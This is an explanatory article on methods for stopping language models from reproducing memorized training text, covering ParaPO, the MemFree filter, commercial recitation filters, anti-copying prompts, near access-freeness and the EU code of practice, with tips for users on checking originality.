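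The goldfish loss also cannot undo earlier memorization. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes further training of 70- and 405-billion-parameter models with half the tokens omitted. Exact copying fell to about the rate for text left out of this training, but rose slightly in the larger model as training continued. That model had probably memorized the omitted tokens during its original training on Wikipedia.

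### Teaching a model to prefer paraphrases

A developer who already has a trained model can teach it to choose different words. Chen and colleagues developed a method for this called ParaPO, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization:

1. Give the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compare its next 32 tokens with the originals.
2. Keep the 16,000 passages that it reproduces most closely.
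3. Have a larger model paraphrase each one.
4. Train the model to prefer the paraphrase y to the memorized passage x.

The last step minimizes

−log σ(β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β × log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, β a scaling factor and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the memorized passage.

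Training on examples from general web pages also reduced copying of other text. The share of book excerpts that the base model Llama 3.1 8B largely reproduced fell from 15.6 to 1.6 percent. Unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen set of texts, cut the rate for books to zero but left copying in creative writing almost unchanged.

The drawback is that the model also loses quotations that people want. Its success rate at giving the opening of a named public-domain book or poem fell from 26.5 to 1.5 percent, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 58.0 to 53.5. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another version with a switch, an instruction that allows or forbids copying, and mixed in ordinary preference data to preserve its other abilities. These are the results for the chat model Tulu 3 8B:

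| Version | Web excerpts copied | Book excerpts copied | 11-word overlap in creative writing | Named texts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with switch, copying forbidden | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO with switch, copying allowed | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

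Setting the switch to forbid copying lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it follows instructions, from 32.8 to 23.9. Someone also has to decide when to allow copying, and a request for a news article may call for both original prose and exact quotations.

ParaPO works mainly on longer copies. In stories by Tulu 3, the overlap for runs of eleven words fell from 7.5 to 3.8 percent, but the overlap for runs of five words fell only from 97.4 to 97.0 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to stop copying partway through a memorized passage. The passage remains in the weights, since the model quotes it again when copying is allowed. The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

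### Blocking exact matches during generation

Software can also intervene while the model is writing. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one such system, MemFree, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it appear in sequence in the training data. If they do, it sets the new token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

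If a model is nearly certain to produce a memorized passage, rejecting the finished answer and trying again may only produce the same passage. MemFree instead makes the model continue with different wording and keeps the rest of the answer.

The lookup has to be fast, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored string but occasionally reports one that isn't there. For 800 gigabytes of training text, an index of all ten-token strings takes 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only repeated strings reduces this to 1.6 gigabytes, but then MemFree can miss a passage that occurs only once.

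MemFree with a full index prevents every exact copy of ten tokens or more, but it doesn't stop near-verbatim copying. When MemFree blocks the most probable word, the next most probable choice is often a misspelling, a different punctuation mark or "&" instead of "and". The model can then return to the memorized passage. If it changes every tenth token of a 50-token passage, 45 of the 50 tokens are still the same, but the overlap rate is zero.

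In tests on repeated training passages, the MemFree filter made the continuations of GPT-Neo models much less like the originals. But the average similarity was still about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the researchers treated anything above 0.75 as a near-verbatim copy. A developer who counts only exact matches will miss this remaining similarity and conclude that the filter works perfectly.

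Exact blocking can also damage answers that must be correct word for word, such as the text of a software licence requested by a programmer. It can still miss personal data, because a phone number is too short for a ten-token filter to catch.

### Filters in commercial products

GitHub lets Copilot users block suggestions that match public code. Ippolito and colleagues reported that in 2022 the filter responded to matches of roughly 150 characters. They also found that copied text sometimes got past it without any special prompting. In one case, Copilot continued the GNU General Public License but wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute" and put a few words in capitals. In others, it made small errors in code or changed the spacing, although GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored spaces.

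The recitations in GitHub's study were about six lines or longer, so a filter for 150-character matches would probably catch most exact copies of that kind. It would miss a distinctive 100-character function. Users could choose whether to turn the filter on, so a company that relies on it also has to check its employees' settings.

Google and OpenAI have used filters for general text. Gemini's "recitation" error withholds the whole answer, including any text that wasn't copied. In 2024, Aerni and colleagues saw OpenAI's models occasionally stop in the middle of a sentence. Cutting an answer off keeps the original text before the copied passage, but the user may already have received the beginning of the copy.

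Little is public about how OpenAI screens ChatGPT's answers for easily reproduced training passages. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes the system as a filter against the regurgitation of protected books and news articles. OpenAI has not published the list of protected works, the minimum match length or how much a passage can be reworded and still be blocked. A filter built from known risks may work well for famous novels and newspapers, but it doesn't protect an obscure tutorial whose text was never tested. Filters can also leak information, because a blocked answer may reveal that a text was in the training data.

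### Telling the model not to copy

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to copy. Aerni and colleagues tested two system prompts on eleven of their fifteen tasks, including tutorials and encyclopedia articles. One was a general assistant prompt, adapted from the one Anthropic used for Claude, with no instruction about copying. The other instructed the model to write completely original text, so that a web search for a few words of the answer would find no match.

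The instruction against copying reduced the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models from about 16 to about 6 percent. For the GPT and Claude models, the rate fell by at least 3 percentage points. The general prompt also helped a little, but had no effect on matches longer than about 100 characters.

The instruction also shortened the longest matches, but the models still sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. This would make sense if a model can easily reword a stock phrase but can't reliably recognize that it is copying a configuration file. Very long matches are so rare that the experiment can't show precisely how much less frequent they became.

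A drop this large in the average can therefore give a false sense of safety, because most of it may come from stock phrases, which carry little legal risk, while the passages that could lead to a lawsuit remain. Other models also may not benefit as much. A similar instruction barely changed Tulu 3's overlap in creative writing, but made the model noticeably worse at recalling texts that users had asked for.

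### A mathematical guarantee

All these remedies rest on tests, and a test can miss the one prompt that leads to a copied passage. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, the formal guarantee that Cohen later criticized. In its strictest version, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every copyrighted work C and every output y,

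p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

Here safe_C is a "safe" model trained without access to C. This model should be extremely unlikely to produce a copy of C, so the real model is also unlikely to produce one if k is small. Suppose the safe model gives a 50-token passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the highest value that models in an earlier experiment gave to passages from books they had never trained on. With k = 20, the real model's probability is at most about 10⁻¹⁰. With k = 50, the limit is 11 percent, which is too high to offer much protection against copying.

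One way to build such a model is to split the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and train a separate model on each half. The combined model gives every possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first model has memorized a passage and the second has never trained on it, the second will give it a very low probability, which normally stops the combined model from reproducing it. The method fails if both halves contain the passage, so it depends on thorough deduplication. It also requires training and running two models.

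The main objection is Cohen's proof that a model can meet the definition and still copy. The rescaling step shows how this can happen even with a single ordinary prompt. If the first model always answers a prompt with the memorized passage, the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other output. Rescaling then raises the passage's probability to 1, however unlikely it was under the second model. The value of k for that prompt is then so large that the guarantee gives no useful protection.

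Near access-freeness also faces a legal objection. It limits how far a model departs from one that never had access to a work, but the legal question is whether the real model copied the work. Cohen cites an argument by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else, but accepts that the method may still give useful protection in practice.

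### The European code of practice

Independent experts wrote the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to help providers comply with the EU's AI Act. Providers that sign the copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to alert users to the prohibition in the documentation.

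These commitments apply even if another company builds the product. This matters because a filter in the provider's own chatbot does not protect the customers of a company that runs the bare model. The provider must also name a contact for copyright holders and let them submit complaints.

The code does not require a particular safeguard, set a maximum match length or specify a test. A provider could therefore argue that an exact-match filter is enough, while a copyright holder could point to the near-verbatim copies that get through. The commitment covers only infringing reproduction of protected works, so it excludes phone numbers and public-domain text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

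### What a user can check

Aerni and colleagues conclude that people who need original text can't rely on a chatbot to provide it, and may have to check the answer themselves. The most useful check is a web search for an exact phrase in quotation marks. The phrase should be distinctive, because a search for "casting long shadows across" will find matches whether or not the model copied anything. It makes sense to test a phrase from each paragraph, since an answer can combine passages from several websites. If an unusual paragraph keeps coming back when the user repeats the request with the chatbot's web search turned off, it is probably memorized.

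Tutorials, encyclopedia articles and code are the most important to check. Comments, error messages and arbitrary numbers are better search terms for code than standard commands. Programmers can also turn on a filter for matching code where one is available.

None of these checks can prove that a text is original. The source may be behind a paywall, in a book that no search engine has indexed, or on a page that has disappeared. An exact search also misses near-verbatim copies, so it helps to try shorter phrases from different parts of a suspicious sentence. When a search does find the source, the user can quote and credit it, ask for permission, or rewrite the passage from the facts, since changing only a few words would still leave a near-verbatim copy.
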